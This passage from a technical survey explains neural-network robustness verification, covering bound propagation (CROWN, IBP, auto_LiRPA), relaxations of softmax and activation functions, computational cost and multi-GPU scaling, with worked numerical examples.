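The exact minimum is 4/6, or 0.67. Bounding each softmax weight separately gives only 0.44, because two weights can then take their minimum of 1/9 without the three weights adding up to 1.

The method helped most on small attention models for MNIST. For telling 0 from 1 with 16 image patches and ε = 0.03, it raised the share of verified images from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits and ε = 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. The gain also depends on the baseline. On synthetic problems with four tokens, an earlier convex relaxation of softmax verified 12.8% and the exact method 18.0%, and neither verified any problems with 32 tokens or more.

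Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better from the score intervals alone. Further gains require tighter intervals or information that intervals omit, such as correlations between scores. Their method loses some of this information because it returns a number rather than a linear function of the input, so on larger models they also compute the CROWN bound and keep the better of the two.

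Attention scores are harder to bound than the softmax applied to them. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the exact worst case of an attention head can be found in polynomial time if the query is fixed and the tokens vary in boxes or ellipsoids. If the query also varies, the problem over boxes is NP-hard even for two tokens. The difficulty thus comes from multiplying a varying query by the keys. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying Transformers to softmax, but their own algorithm is consistent with Ataei's result, because the softmax step is easy once the score intervals are fixed.

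Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten these products. An earlier Transformer verifier, CROWN-BaF, always uses the same McCormick plane of each pair. Liu and colleagues write the lower of the two upper planes U1 and U2 as

min(U1, U2) = U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2)

and replace the ReLU by its lower line with slope α. The result is (1 − α)U1 + αU2, which is the same family of planes that Shi and colleagues had used. They tested it on sentiment classifiers, with changes to one word at a time, and measured the largest perturbation they could prove harmless. With one layer, the gain over CROWN-BaF was small or absent. With six layers, optimising α gave a radius up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, the best gain was about 2.7 times.

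Better planes still relax one operation at a time. Ataei shows that any such method adds up the worst second-order errors of the separate operations, even if no single input causes them all. IBP's bounds in the example network are loose for a similar reason, since it adds the maxima of a1 and a2. Ataei's alternative optimises over scores, weights and values jointly. It represents the lower side of the exponential exactly and uses a chord above it, whose error is bounded by the chord formula. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, the resulting bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN (CROWN with optimised slopes), typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each bound covers a single head, so a proof about the whole model would have to combine all 144 with the other layers.

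### Adding an operation to a verifier

α,β-CROWN represents a network as a graph of elementary operations. Li and colleagues explain that it can handle any operation that comes with an efficiently computable linear relaxation. Their list of supported operations includes division, powers, logarithms, trigonometric functions, maxima, GELU and softmax. For a function not on the list, a user can write a new relaxation or build the function from supported ones. Building it from parts is easier, but it adds steps that need their own intermediate bounds, and it can lose the connection between the parts, as in the x² example.

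Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, automate the first option. They fix the slope m and compute how far the line has to shift:

b = max of σ(z) − mz over [l, u]

The line mz + b is then a valid upper line for any m, and the minimum in place of the maximum gives a lower line. For tanh, the extremes can occur only at an endpoint or where tanh has slope m, at z = ±artanh √(1 − m). With m = 0.6 on [−1, 2], there are four points to check:

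| z | −1 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh z − 0.6z | −0.16 | −0.19 | 0.19 | −0.24 |

So tanh z lies between 0.6z − 0.24 and 0.6z + 0.19 on the whole interval. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of four-point test to check such lines inside cryptographic proofs.

An upper line with slope 0.9 is valid on [−1, 2] but not worth trying, because the line with slope 0.82 meets it at the left end and is lower everywhere else. The useful upper slopes run from 0.07 to 0.82, and they give exactly the tangents in the earlier table. Kern and colleagues compute this range for each neuron and search only within it. Without this restriction, they verified 79 images instead of 86 for one activation function and 25 instead of 32 for another.

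For functions such as GELU, there is no formula for the points with a given slope, so Kern and colleagues enclose the function between two piecewise linear ones, built once before the search for slopes begins. The construction requires only a Lipschitz constant, a number L that the function's steepness never exceeds. Between two sampled points, the function can't fall below the V formed by a line of slope −L from the left point and a line of slope L from the right one. The algorithm repeatedly samples at the bottom of the deepest V until the remaining error is small.

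They tested the method on 100 MNIST images per activation function with ε = 8/255. The table's first results column gives the number of images for which PGD found no counterexample, so no verifier could exceed it. The last column gives the result of the best of three tools that compute fixed lines for general activation functions.

| Activation function | PGD limit | Kern and colleagues | α-CROWN | Best fixed lines |
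|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 75 | 70 | 73 |
| Swish, z·sigmoid(z) | 86 | 76 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish, z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)) | 92 | 66 | 6 | 28 |
| LiSHT, z·tanh(z) | 95 | 86 | 9 | 11 |
| AtanSq, arctan(z)² − z | 88 | 25 | 3 | 16 |
| LogLog, 1 − exp(−e^z) | 85 | 32 | failed | 24 |

The gain is large where α-CROWN has to build the function from parts and small for GELU, which has its own relaxation. On a tanh network, the optimised versions verified 21 and 20 images, and on a sigmoid network both verified 33. On CIFAR-10, Kern and colleagues verified at most two more images than the best tool with fixed lines. Their method therefore mainly helps with unusual functions and reduces programming. Its relaxations take 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN for the same functions. The optimised version is usually slower, however. On MNIST, it took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN on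 four of the functions, but less than half as long on Mish, which α-CROWN splits into many steps.

Other work automates parts of the design. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) uses automated algorithm configuration to design the lines for sigmoid and tanh, and *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) looks for the tightest lines for the sigmoid. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) goes beyond activation functions and generates whole bounding rules, guided by a cost function based on soundness.

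A mistake in a single rule can invalidate every proof that uses it. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a method for checking the rules. It represents an arbitrary network symbolically, adding only the neurons that a rule refers to, so one proof can cover every network to which the rule applies.

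## Passing linear bounds backward through the network

Once every hidden pre-activation has a proven interval, the verifier can bound each activation function with an upper and a lower line and combine these lines into one linear bound on the output. CROWN and DeepPoly work backwards. They write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, then rewrite that sum in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the input is left. For now, we assume that interval arithmetic has supplied the intervals.

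### One pass through the example network

In the example network, h1, h2 and p2 lie in [−2, 2], and IBP puts p1 in [−1, 3]. The aim is an upper bound on y = ReLU(p1) + ReLU(p2).

Both ReLUs have coefficient 1. Since a larger ReLU value makes y larger, an upper bound on y needs the upper line for each:

- ReLU(p1) ≤ 0.75·p1 + 0.75
- ReLU(p2) ≤ 0.5·p2 + 1

Adding them gives y ≤ 0.75·p1 + 0.5·p2 + 1.75. The next step is exact, because p1 and p2 are linear in a1 and a2:

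0.75·(a1 + a2 − 1) + 0.5·(a1 − a2) + 1.75 = 1.25·a1 + 0.25·a2 + 1

Both coefficients are again positive, so a1 and a2 also get their upper lines, h1/2 + 1 and h2/2 + 1. This gives 0.625·h1 + 0.125·h2 + 2.5. Substituting h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 gives the final bound:

y ≤ 0.75·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2.5

Its largest value on the box is 3.75, at x1 = x2 = 1. The true maximum is 3, and IBP gave an upper bound of 5. The backward pass therefore proves that y stays below 4, which IBP could not.

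The last column of this table shows the bound the verifier would get by stopping at each stage and inserting the intervals it has there:

| Bound written in | Coefficients | Constant | Bound on y if stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(p1), ReLU(p2) | 1, 1 | 0 | 5 |
| p1, p2 | 0.75, 0.5 | 1.75 | 5 |
| a1, a2 | 1.25, 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| h1, h2 | 0.625, 0.125 | 2.5 | 4 |
| x1, x2 | 0.75, 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

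Most of the gain comes at a1 and a2. Raising a2 raises p1 but lowers p2, and the two effects largely cancel, leaving a coefficient of only 0.25. The IBP bound of 5 requires a2 to be 2 in one place and 0 in the other. Salman and colleagues describe IBP as the special case in which the verifier goes back only one layer and treats that layer as the input.

### Negative coefficients

Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. An upper bound on the output therefore uses the upper line for each neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each neuron with a negative one. A lower bound uses the opposite line in each case.

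Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a small network in which both signs occur. Its inputs are x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3], and it computes

- s1 = 2·x1 + x2, in [−5, 7]
- s2 = −3·x1 + 4·x2, in [−10, 18]
- q1 = 4·ReLU(s1) − 2·ReLU(s2), in [−36, 28]
- q2 = 2·ReLU(s1) + ReLU(s2), in [0, 32]
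- f = −2·ReLU(q1) + ReLU(q2)

The intervals come from IBP, which bounds f by [−56, 32]. For a lower bound on f, the backward pass goes as follows:

1. ReLU(q1) has coefficient −2, so it gets its upper line, 0.4375·q1 + 15.75. ReLU(q2) equals q2, because q2 is never negative. This gives f ≥ −0.875·q1 + q2 − 31.5.
2. Substituting q1 and q2 gives f ≥ −1.5·ReLU(s1) + 2.75·ReLU(s2) − 31.5.
3. ReLU(s1) has a negative coefficient and gets its upper line, about 0.583·s1 + 2.917. ReLU(s2) has a positive one and gets its lower line, for which Marzari and colleagues choose slope 0. This gives f ≥ −0.875·s1 − 35.875.
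4. Substituting s1 gives f ≥ −1.75·x1 − 0.875·x2 − 35.875, which is lowest at x1 = 2, x2 = 3, where it equals −42.

The upper bound needs different lines for the same neurons. ReLU(q1) gets its lower line, the constant 0, and both ReLU(s1) and ReLU(s2) get their upper lines. This gives an upper bound of about 24.3. The pass has narrowed the interval from [−56, 32] to [−42, 24.3], while the exact range is about [−33, 18.9].

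Choosing the wrong line can lead to a false proof. If the verifier used the lower line for ReLU(q1) in step 1, it would conclude that f ≥ q2 ≥ 0, even though f = −33 at x1 = 2, x2 = 1.5.

### The matrix form

Suppose the verifier has reached a layer with the bound y ≤ c·a + d, where c is a row of coefficients, d is a constant and a = ReLU(z). The pre-activations are z = Wa′ + b, where a′ is the output of the layer before. For each neuron, the verifier picks a line by the sign of its entry in c. It puts the chosen slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D and the chosen intercepts in a vector t. Then

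c·a + d ≤ c(Dz + t) + d = (cDW)a′ + c(t + Db) + d

So one step back replaces the coefficients c by cDW and adds c(t + Db) to the constant. In the example network, the first step has c = (1, 1), slopes 0.75 and 0.5, and intercepts 0.75 and 1. The new coefficients are (1.25, 0.25) and the new constant is 1, as before.

Repeating the step down to the input gives the form that Xu and colleagues use in *Fast and Complete*. For a network with L linear layers,

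y ≤ W_L · D_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · D_1 · W_1 · x + d

The lower bound has the same form but uses different matrices D. For a classifier, Zhang and colleagues recommend starting the backward pass from the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. This merges the claim being verified into the last layer, as Gowal and colleagues do for IBP.

For a single output, each step multiplies a row vector by a matrix. A verifier can also bound many neurons of one layer together by stacking their rows into a matrix, but the signs of the coefficients usually differ from row to row, so each row needs its own choice of lines. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the stacked coefficients entry by entry with a table of slopes. In Fast-Lin, the upper and lower lines are parallel, so all rows can share the same slopes.

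### Concretisation

The final bound c·x + d is linear, so the IBP formula gives its worst value over a box exactly. If L and U hold the lower and upper ends of the input intervals, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the positive and negative parts of c, then

maximum = c⁺·U + c⁻·L + d

and swapping L and U gives the minimum. Here the verifier applies the formula only once, after the coefficients have had the chance to cancel.

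Zhang and colleagues give a formula for other regions too. An ℓp ball of radius ε around x0 contains every x whose difference from x0 has an ℓp norm of at most ε. Writing x = x0 + εv, where v has norm at most 1, turns the bound into c·x0 + d + ε(c·v). The largest possible value of c·v is, by definition, the dual norm of c. For the ℓp norm this is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so

maximum = c·x0 + d + ε‖c‖_q

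The minimum has −ε in place of +ε and uses the coefficients and constant of the lower bound. Applied to 0.75·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2.5, with centre 0 and radius 1, the formula gives:

| Limit on the change to the input | Dual norm of the coefficients | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any coordinate (ℓ∞, the box) | Sum of absolute values, 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | Euclidean length, 0.90 | 3.40 |
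| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) | Largest absolute value, 0.75 | 3.25 |

The last two bounds are valid because both balls lie inside the box. However, these bounds use intermediate bounds computed for the whole box. On the ℓ1 ball, h1 and h2 lie in [−1, 1], and interval arithmetic then puts p1 and p2 in [−1, 1] too. A new pass with these intervals gives y ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, so y ≤ 1.5. The true maximum on this ball is 1.

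For the same reason, the bound is not linear in ε, even though ε appears only once in the formula. Changing ε changes the intermediate bounds, which change the slopes and the coefficients c. Zhang and colleagues therefore use binary search to find the largest perturbation they can prove harmless, recomputing all the bounds for each ε they try.

The region can be any set over which the verifier can find the worst value of a linear function, not just a ball. In the auto_LiRPA paper, Xu and colleagues verify a sentiment classifier against replacing words with synonyms, using dynamic programming to find the worst combination of replacements.

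### Why the bound is sound, and what it loses

Each step of an upper-bound pass replaces an expression with one that is at least as large on every input in the region. Substituting a linear layer leaves the value unchanged. Replacing a nonlinearity with its upper or lower line, chosen by the sign of its coefficient, never decreases the value, because each pre-activation stays within its interval. The final expression is therefore an upper bound on the original one throughout the region.

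Since linear layers and concretisation over a box are exact, all the error enters at the activation functions. In the example, one can trace it at x1 = x2 = 1, where both y and its bound reach their maximum:

| Neuron | Value before ReLU | True output | Upper line | Coefficient | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| h1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0 |
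| h2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The contributions add up to 0.75, the difference between 3.75 and 3. The largest comes from p1, whose line has to cover values up to 3 although p1 never exceeds 1.

Besides unstable neurons and loose bounds in early layers, Salman and colleagues identify the intervals as a source of looseness because they omit relationships between neurons in the same layer. The backward pass recovers some of these relationships through its coefficients, but each neuron's line still depends only on that neuron's interval.

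With badly chosen lower lines, the pass can even do worse than IBP. CROWN's rule from 2018 uses slope 1 for every unstable neuron in the example network. The lower bound on y is then

y ≥ p1 + p2 = 2·a1 − 1 ≥ 2·h1 − 1 = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1

and its minimum is −5. IBP gives 0, which is exact. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier that computes both can keep the better one.

A weighted sum of linear functions is still linear, so linear bounds stay linear however many layers the pass goes through. Curves could follow an activation function more closely, but they are harder to combine. Zhang and colleagues also tried parabolas, which make the bound a quadratic function of the previous layer after one substitution. Maximizing that function is in general a non-convex problem, but they show how to choose the parabolas so that it becomes convex, and then solve it numerically.

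### Networks that are not simple chains

In many architectures, a value feeds into more than one later operation. A skip connection, for example, adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Researchers first adapted the backward pass by hand to residual networks, recurrent networks and Transformers. Xu and colleagues then generalised it in auto_LiRPA to any computation graph (a graph of elementary operations).

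For an upper bound on a single output, the algorithm works like this:

1. Give the output node coefficient 1 and every other node coefficient 0.
2. Pick a node that has received contributions from every later node that uses it and affects the output. Replace it by its upper linear function if its coefficient is positive and by its lower one if the coefficient is negative.
3. Add the resulting coefficients to those already stored at the node's own inputs, add the constant to a running total, and reset the node's coefficient to 0.
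4. Repeat until only input nodes have non-zero coefficients.

An addition node passes its coefficient unchanged to each of its inputs. A product node uses one of its McCormick planes, which gives one coefficient to each factor. At every stage, the running total plus the sum of each coefficient times its node's value is an upper bound on the output y. The bound starts as y ≤ y, and each replacement keeps it valid.

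Suppose we add a skip connection to the example network, so that the output becomes y − x1. The coefficients of x1 from the two paths add, 0.75 through the layers and −1 through the skip connection, so the upper bound is −0.25·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2.5, which is at most 3.25. Bounding y and −x1 separately would give 3.75 + 1 = 4.75. The true maximum of y − x1 is 2.

Waiting for all contributions in step 2 also makes the bound tighter. In the example network, a2 receives 0.75 from p1 and −0.5 from p2. Their sum, 0.25, is positive, so the verifier uses only the upper line. If it handled the two contributions separately, it would use the upper line for the first and the lower line for the second. The bound would still be sound, but it would rise from 3.75 to 4.25, regardless of the lower line's slope. The verifier would also repeat work for every path from a node to the output, and a deep network can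 have a huge number of paths.

The forward mode in auto_LiRPA has the same weakness. It computes linear bounds on each node in terms of the input, starting from the first layer. By the time it combines p1 and p2, it has already used the upper line of a2 in the bound on p1 and the lower line in the bound on p2. With the same intervals, it also gives 4.25.

The input nodes can include the network's weights. Xu and colleagues use this to bound how much the training loss can change when the weights change, and to train a network whose loss is provably flat around its final weights. A layer with varying weights multiplies two uncertain quantities, so its linear part also needs a relaxation.

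### Comparison with gradient backpropagation

Like backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, a bounding pass moves from the output to the inputs, multiplies by a local slope at each operation and adds the contributions that meet at a node. According to Li and colleagues, a bounding pass takes about as long as a gradient pass when the intermediate bounds are given.

For a ReLU, backpropagation uses slope 0 or 1, depending on the neuron's value at one particular input. The bounding pass instead uses a line that bounds the ReLU over the neuron's whole interval. It chooses the line by the sign of the incoming coefficient and carries the line's intercept along. In the example network, the gradient of y is (2, 2) at x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.5, and (0, 0) at x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0. The upper bound's coefficients, (0.75, 0.5), match neither gradient, but the bound holds everywhere in the box,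 including at these two points. If no neuron is unstable, both methods use the same slopes, the coefficients equal the gradient, and the bound is exact.

### The same computation as a dual problem

Wong and Kolter derived essentially the same backward pass from linear programming. Once linear inequalities replace the ReLUs, bounding the output is a linear program. The variables of its dual are multipliers on the constraints, and any feasible choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, even if it is not optimal.

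Salman and colleagues show that the backward pass solves this dual greedily. It starts at the output and sets each layer's multipliers by a closed formula that depends only on those already chosen, which it never revises. For the linear program that minimises −y in the example, the multipliers are (1, 1), (0.75, 0.5), (1.25, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.125), which equal the coefficients in the first table. With the appropriate lower slopes, this procedure gives Wong and Kolter's algorithm, Fast-Lin or CROWN.

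## Computing intermediate bounds by repeating the procedure at every layer

The backward pass can bound any weighted sum of a layer's values, as long as every earlier nonlinearity already has its lines. A hidden pre-activation is such a sum, so the verifier can treat it as the output, run the backward pass through the layers before it, and concretise the result to get l and u. It then uses l and u to build the neuron's lines and moves on to the next layer.

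The first layer needs no lines, so the recursion ends there. The second layer needs only the first layer's lines, the third needs those of the first two, and so on up to the output. Li and colleagues describe the same method for general computation graphs. For each node whose input needs an interval, the verifier runs the backward algorithm on the subgraph that ends at that input.

The following steps compute an upper bound on a single output of a network with L hidden layers, where W[k] and b[k] are the weights and biases of layer k.

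```
for k = 1 to L:
    for each neuron i in layer k:
        u = BACKWARD(row i of W[k], entry i of b[k], k, upper)
        l = BACKWARD(row i of W[k], entry i of b[k], k, lower)
        store the upper and lower lines for the interval [l, u]
return BACKWARD(output weights, output bias, L + 1, upper)

BACKWARD(c, d, k, side):
    # bounds c·a + d, where a is the output of layer k − 1
    for j = k − 1 down to 1:
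        for each neuron in layer j, pick its upper or lower line
            according to side and the sign of its entry in c
        D = diagonal matrix of the chosen slopes
        t = vector of the chosen intercepts
        d = d + c·t + c·D·b[j]
        c = c·D·W[j]
    if side is upper: return the maximum of c·x + d over the region
    if side is lower: return the minimum of c·x + d over the region
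```

When k = 1, the inner loop has no iterations, so the procedure goes straight to concretisation. Zhong and colleagues describe the procedure as an outer forward pass with an inner backward pass.

Soundness follows by induction. If the intervals for all earlier layers are valid, the lines computed from them are valid, so the backward pass gives valid intervals for the next layer. Because each layer's intervals depend on those of earlier layers, looseness can build up from layer to layer.

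Storing the lines makes the procedure faster. A program that recomputed all earlier layers each time it needed them would process one layer to bound layer 1, two to bound layer 2, four to bound layer 3 and 512 to bound layer 10. With stored lines, it processes each layer once. But the stored values are valid only for one input region, so a new image or a larger perturbation requires a new run.

### The recursion on the example network

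In the example network, h1 and h2 lie in [−2, 2], which is exact. Both ReLUs in the first layer get the upper line h/2 + 1, and we again use slope 0 for the lower lines. The backward pass for p1 = a1 + a2 − 1 gives

p1 ≤ (h1/2 + 1) + (h2/2 + 1) − 1 = x1 + 1

which is at most 2. IBP gave 3. The improvement comes from x2, which raises h1 and lowers h2 by the same amount and so cancels. The lower bound is −1, as before, and the pass for p2 returns [−2, 2], which IBP had already found.

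The upper line for ReLU(p1) now has to cover only [−1, 2] and becomes 0.667·p1 + 0.667. The final pass is otherwise the same as before:

1. y ≤ 0.667·p1 + 0.5·p2 + 1.667
2. Substituting p1 and p2 gives 1.167·a1 + 0.167·a2 + 1.
3. The upper lines for a1 and a2 give 0.583·h1 + 0.083·h2 + 2.333.
4. Substituting h1 and h2 gives y ≤ 0.667·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2.333.

The maximum is 3.5, compared with 3.75 when the intermediate bounds came from IBP. At x1 = x2 = 1, the error from p1's line falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The line for a2 is unchanged, but its error also falls, from 0.25 to 0.17, because p1's flatter line gives a2 a smaller coefficient.

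### What the recursion costs

One step of the backward pass multiplies a row of n coefficients by an n × n weight matrix, which takes n² multiplications. A single output has one row, so the backward pass through L layers takes about L·n² multiplications, roughly as many as evaluating the network once.

A hidden layer has n neurons, and each needs its own row, so one step takes n³ multiplications. Layer k needs k − 1 steps. If the input also has n coordinates, the total for all hidden layers is

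(0 + 1 + … + (L − 1)) · n³ = L(L − 1)/2 · n³

for the upper bounds, and the same again for the lower bounds. This is on the order of L²n³, the figure that Zhang and colleagues give in the original CROWN paper.

For a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, computing the upper intermediate bounds takes 45 billion multiplications, while the final pass takes about 10 million. Almost all the work therefore goes into intermediate bounds. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples that work, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

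Measured times grow more slowly than this. On one processor core, CROWN took about 17 seconds per image on a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, and about 49 seconds on one with six layers of 2,048. The formula predicts that the second network should take about six times as long as the first, but it took about three times as long. Large matrix products tend to use a processor more efficiently than small ones, which may explain part of the difference.

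The rows of one layer don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute them all at once. It has to compute the layers in order, because each one uses the lines from all the earlier layers.

### Memory in convolutional networks

Memory is often a tighter limit than time, especially in convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A layer with 32 channels of 32 × 32 values has 32,768 neurons, but with 3 × 3 filters and 32 input channels it needs only 9,216 weights. The backward pass, however, needs a coefficient for each pairing of a neuron in one layer with a neuron in the other. For two layers of this size, that is about 1.07 billion coefficients, or 4.3 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each, and the lower and upper bounds need separate matrices.

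Many of these coefficients are zero when the two layers are close together, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image. The patches grow with every layer the pass crosses, so the saving shrinks. A verifier can also process the rows in batches, which uses less memory but reduces parallelism.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports an early example of this limit. Their implementation of CROWN used more than 12 gigabytes of memory to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. A larger network didn't fit on their GPU, and verifying each image on a CPU took about half an hour.

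### Intervals for the hidden layers

The simplest way to avoid this extra computation is to take all intermediate bounds from IBP and run the backward pass only once, from the output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call this combination CROWN-IBP in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). It gave the bound of 3.75 in the example network.

They developed it for training, where the program has to recompute the bounds after every change to the weights. Training with linear relaxations at every layer can take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training. On a small MNIST network, Wong and Kolter's method took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory, even with random projections to speed it up.

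Pure IBP training is fast, but its bounds are so loose at the start that training often fails. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore train on a weighted average of the CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds, which is valid because both bounds are valid. They start with CROWN-IBP and gradually shift the weight to IBP. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, this left 7.02% of test images without a robustness proof, compared with 8.55% for the IBP baseline. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it left 46.03%, compared with 55.88% for the baseline.

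The final pass still needs one row for each output, which requires a lot of computation when there are hundreds of classes. Xu and colleagues avoid this during training by including the loss function in the network and bounding the loss, which is a single number. This let them train on datasets with many more classes, such as Tiny ImageNet.

### Linear bounds computed forward

A second option is auto_LiRPA's forward mode, which stores linear bounds on every neuron as functions of the input and computes the next layer's bounds from them, without a new pass back to the input.

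With n0 input coordinates, each layer stores n × n0 coefficients per side, and one step takes on the order of n²·n0 multiplications. The total grows linearly with depth. The forward mode is especially cheap when the input is small, as in many control problems:

| Source of intermediate bounds | Order of multiplications | L = 10, n = 1,000, n0 = 1,000 | L = 10, n = 1,000, n0 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
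| IBP | L·n² | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |
| Forward mode | L·n²·n0 | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Backward pass at every layer | L²·n³ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |

The price is the early choice of lines, which makes the bounds looser.

Lyu and colleagues reach nearly the same method by shortening the backward pass. The pass can stop after v layers, before it reaches the input, and substitute the linear functions already stored for that layer. This loses less precision than substituting intervals, because the linear functions preserve how the neurons depend on shared inputs. With v = 1, the method is a forward pass, which they call linear bound propagation (LBP). Larger values of v require an amount of computation between that of LBP and CROWN.

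For the second hidden layer, LBP and the full backward pass give the same intervals because only one layer of ReLUs comes before it. The intervals can differ from the third layer on.

### Combining the methods

A verifier can use a cheap method for the hidden layers and a better one for the output. Lyu and colleagues use LBP for the hidden layers and then a backward pass from the output, a hybrid they call CROWN-LBP. The example network shows how the two choices interact, with slope 0 for all lower lines:

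| Hidden layers | Output | Interval for p1 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | IBP | [−1, 3] | 5 |
| LBP | LBP | [−1, 2] | 4 |
| IBP | Backward pass | [−1, 3] | 3.75 |
| LBP | Backward pass | [−1, 2] | 3.5 |
| Backward pass | Backward pass | [−1, 2] | 3.5 |

In this example, a backward pass at the output helps more than better intermediate bounds do. LBP has a tighter interval for p1 than CROWN-IBP but gives a worse bound on y. However, the example understates the effect of intermediate bounds, because looseness accumulates little over only two hidden layers.

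Lyu and colleagues timed the methods on a normally trained MNIST classifier, using one GPU:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| IBP | 0.006 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.011 |
| LBP | 0.027 |
| CROWN-LBP | 0.032 |
| CROWN | 0.25 |

CROWN-LBP took about an eighth as long as CROWN. Lyu and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable choice of lines, CROWN is never looser than CROWN-LBP, CROWN-LBP is never looser than LBP or CROWN-IBP, and none of these is looser than IBP. Neither LBP nor CROWN-IBP is always tighter than the other.

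### Skipping stable neurons

A verifier can also save work by skipping the backward pass for any ReLU that IBP already proves stable. The relaxation of a stable ReLU is exact, so a tighter interval would not change it, and omitting the neuron's row does not loosen any later backward pass.

If IBP leaves 50 neurons unstable in a layer of 1,000, the verifier needs 50 rows instead of 1,000, which cuts that layer's work by a factor of 20. The saving depends heavily on how the network was trained. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable in a normally trained network, so skipping the rest would save almost nothing. In networks trained with IBP, most neurons were "dead", meaning their pre-activations were never positive.

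The shortcut doesn't work for tanh, GELU or products, which all benefit from tighter intervals.

### Splitting the work across GPUs

If the matrices don't fit on one GPU, the verifier can spread them over several. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from large-model training to α,β-CROWN and tests them on two GPUs.

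Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the backward pass's coefficients, so each GPU does half of each layer's work. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this nearly halved the peak memory per GPU, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

Deeper networks also need intermediate bounds for neurons inside the split layers. A backward pass for these neurons would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin use IBP for them instead. They then compared the resulting output bounds with those from ordinary CROWN on one GPU. The networks were MNIST classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, and ε was 0.02:

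| Layers | Largest change in the lower bound | Largest change in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 792 | 750 |

The two-layer network needed no substituted intervals, and its bounds matched up to rounding. All the bounds remained sound, but with six layers, the loss of several hundred units is probably far larger than any difference between two class scores, so the six-layer bounds would be useless for proving robustness.

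Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain this growth by the way IBP handles widths. Subtracting the IBP formula for l from the one for u gives

u − l = |W|(M − m)

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Positive and negative weights therefore can't cancel, and every layer multiplies the widths by |W|. Over k layers, the widths grow on the order of ρᵏ, where ρ is the spectral radius of |W| (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues). In the example network, every entry of |W| in the two hidden layers is 1 and ρ is 2, so each linear step doubles the widths. The ReLUs between the two layers halve them again, from 4 to 2, but in general a ReLU need not shrink an interval at all.

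The same analysis applies to CROWN-IBP on one GPU. It explains why interval bounds can be good enough for a shallow network but fail badly on a deeper one with similar weights.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage of the weights. At each layer, every GPU collects the full weight matrix from the others, uses it and then deletes it. The arithmetic is the same as on one GPU, so CROWN can run its backward pass at every layer, and the bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU.

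This technique saves less memory, because every GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices. For a network with four layers of 8,192 neurons, peak memory fell from 14.8 to 9.8 gigabytes. Across wide networks, the reduction was 34% to 39%. Counting matrices predicts a reduction of only about 12% to 20% for four layers on two GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to overheads in the single-GPU run that the count leaves out.

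When a verifier optimises its slopes and divides the problem into cases, the slope parameters take up more memory than the weights or the coefficients, because the verifier stores separate ones for every neuron, target and case. For the six-layer MNIST network, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes and the weights only 1.5 megabytes, so splitting the weights saved no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting the slopes as the next step.

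### When CROWN is looser than intervals

Badly chosen lower lines can make a backward pass looser than IBP, and on networks trained with IBP the effect can be severe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP and then measured the share of test images that each method failed to verify:

| Dataset | ε | IBP | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
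| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
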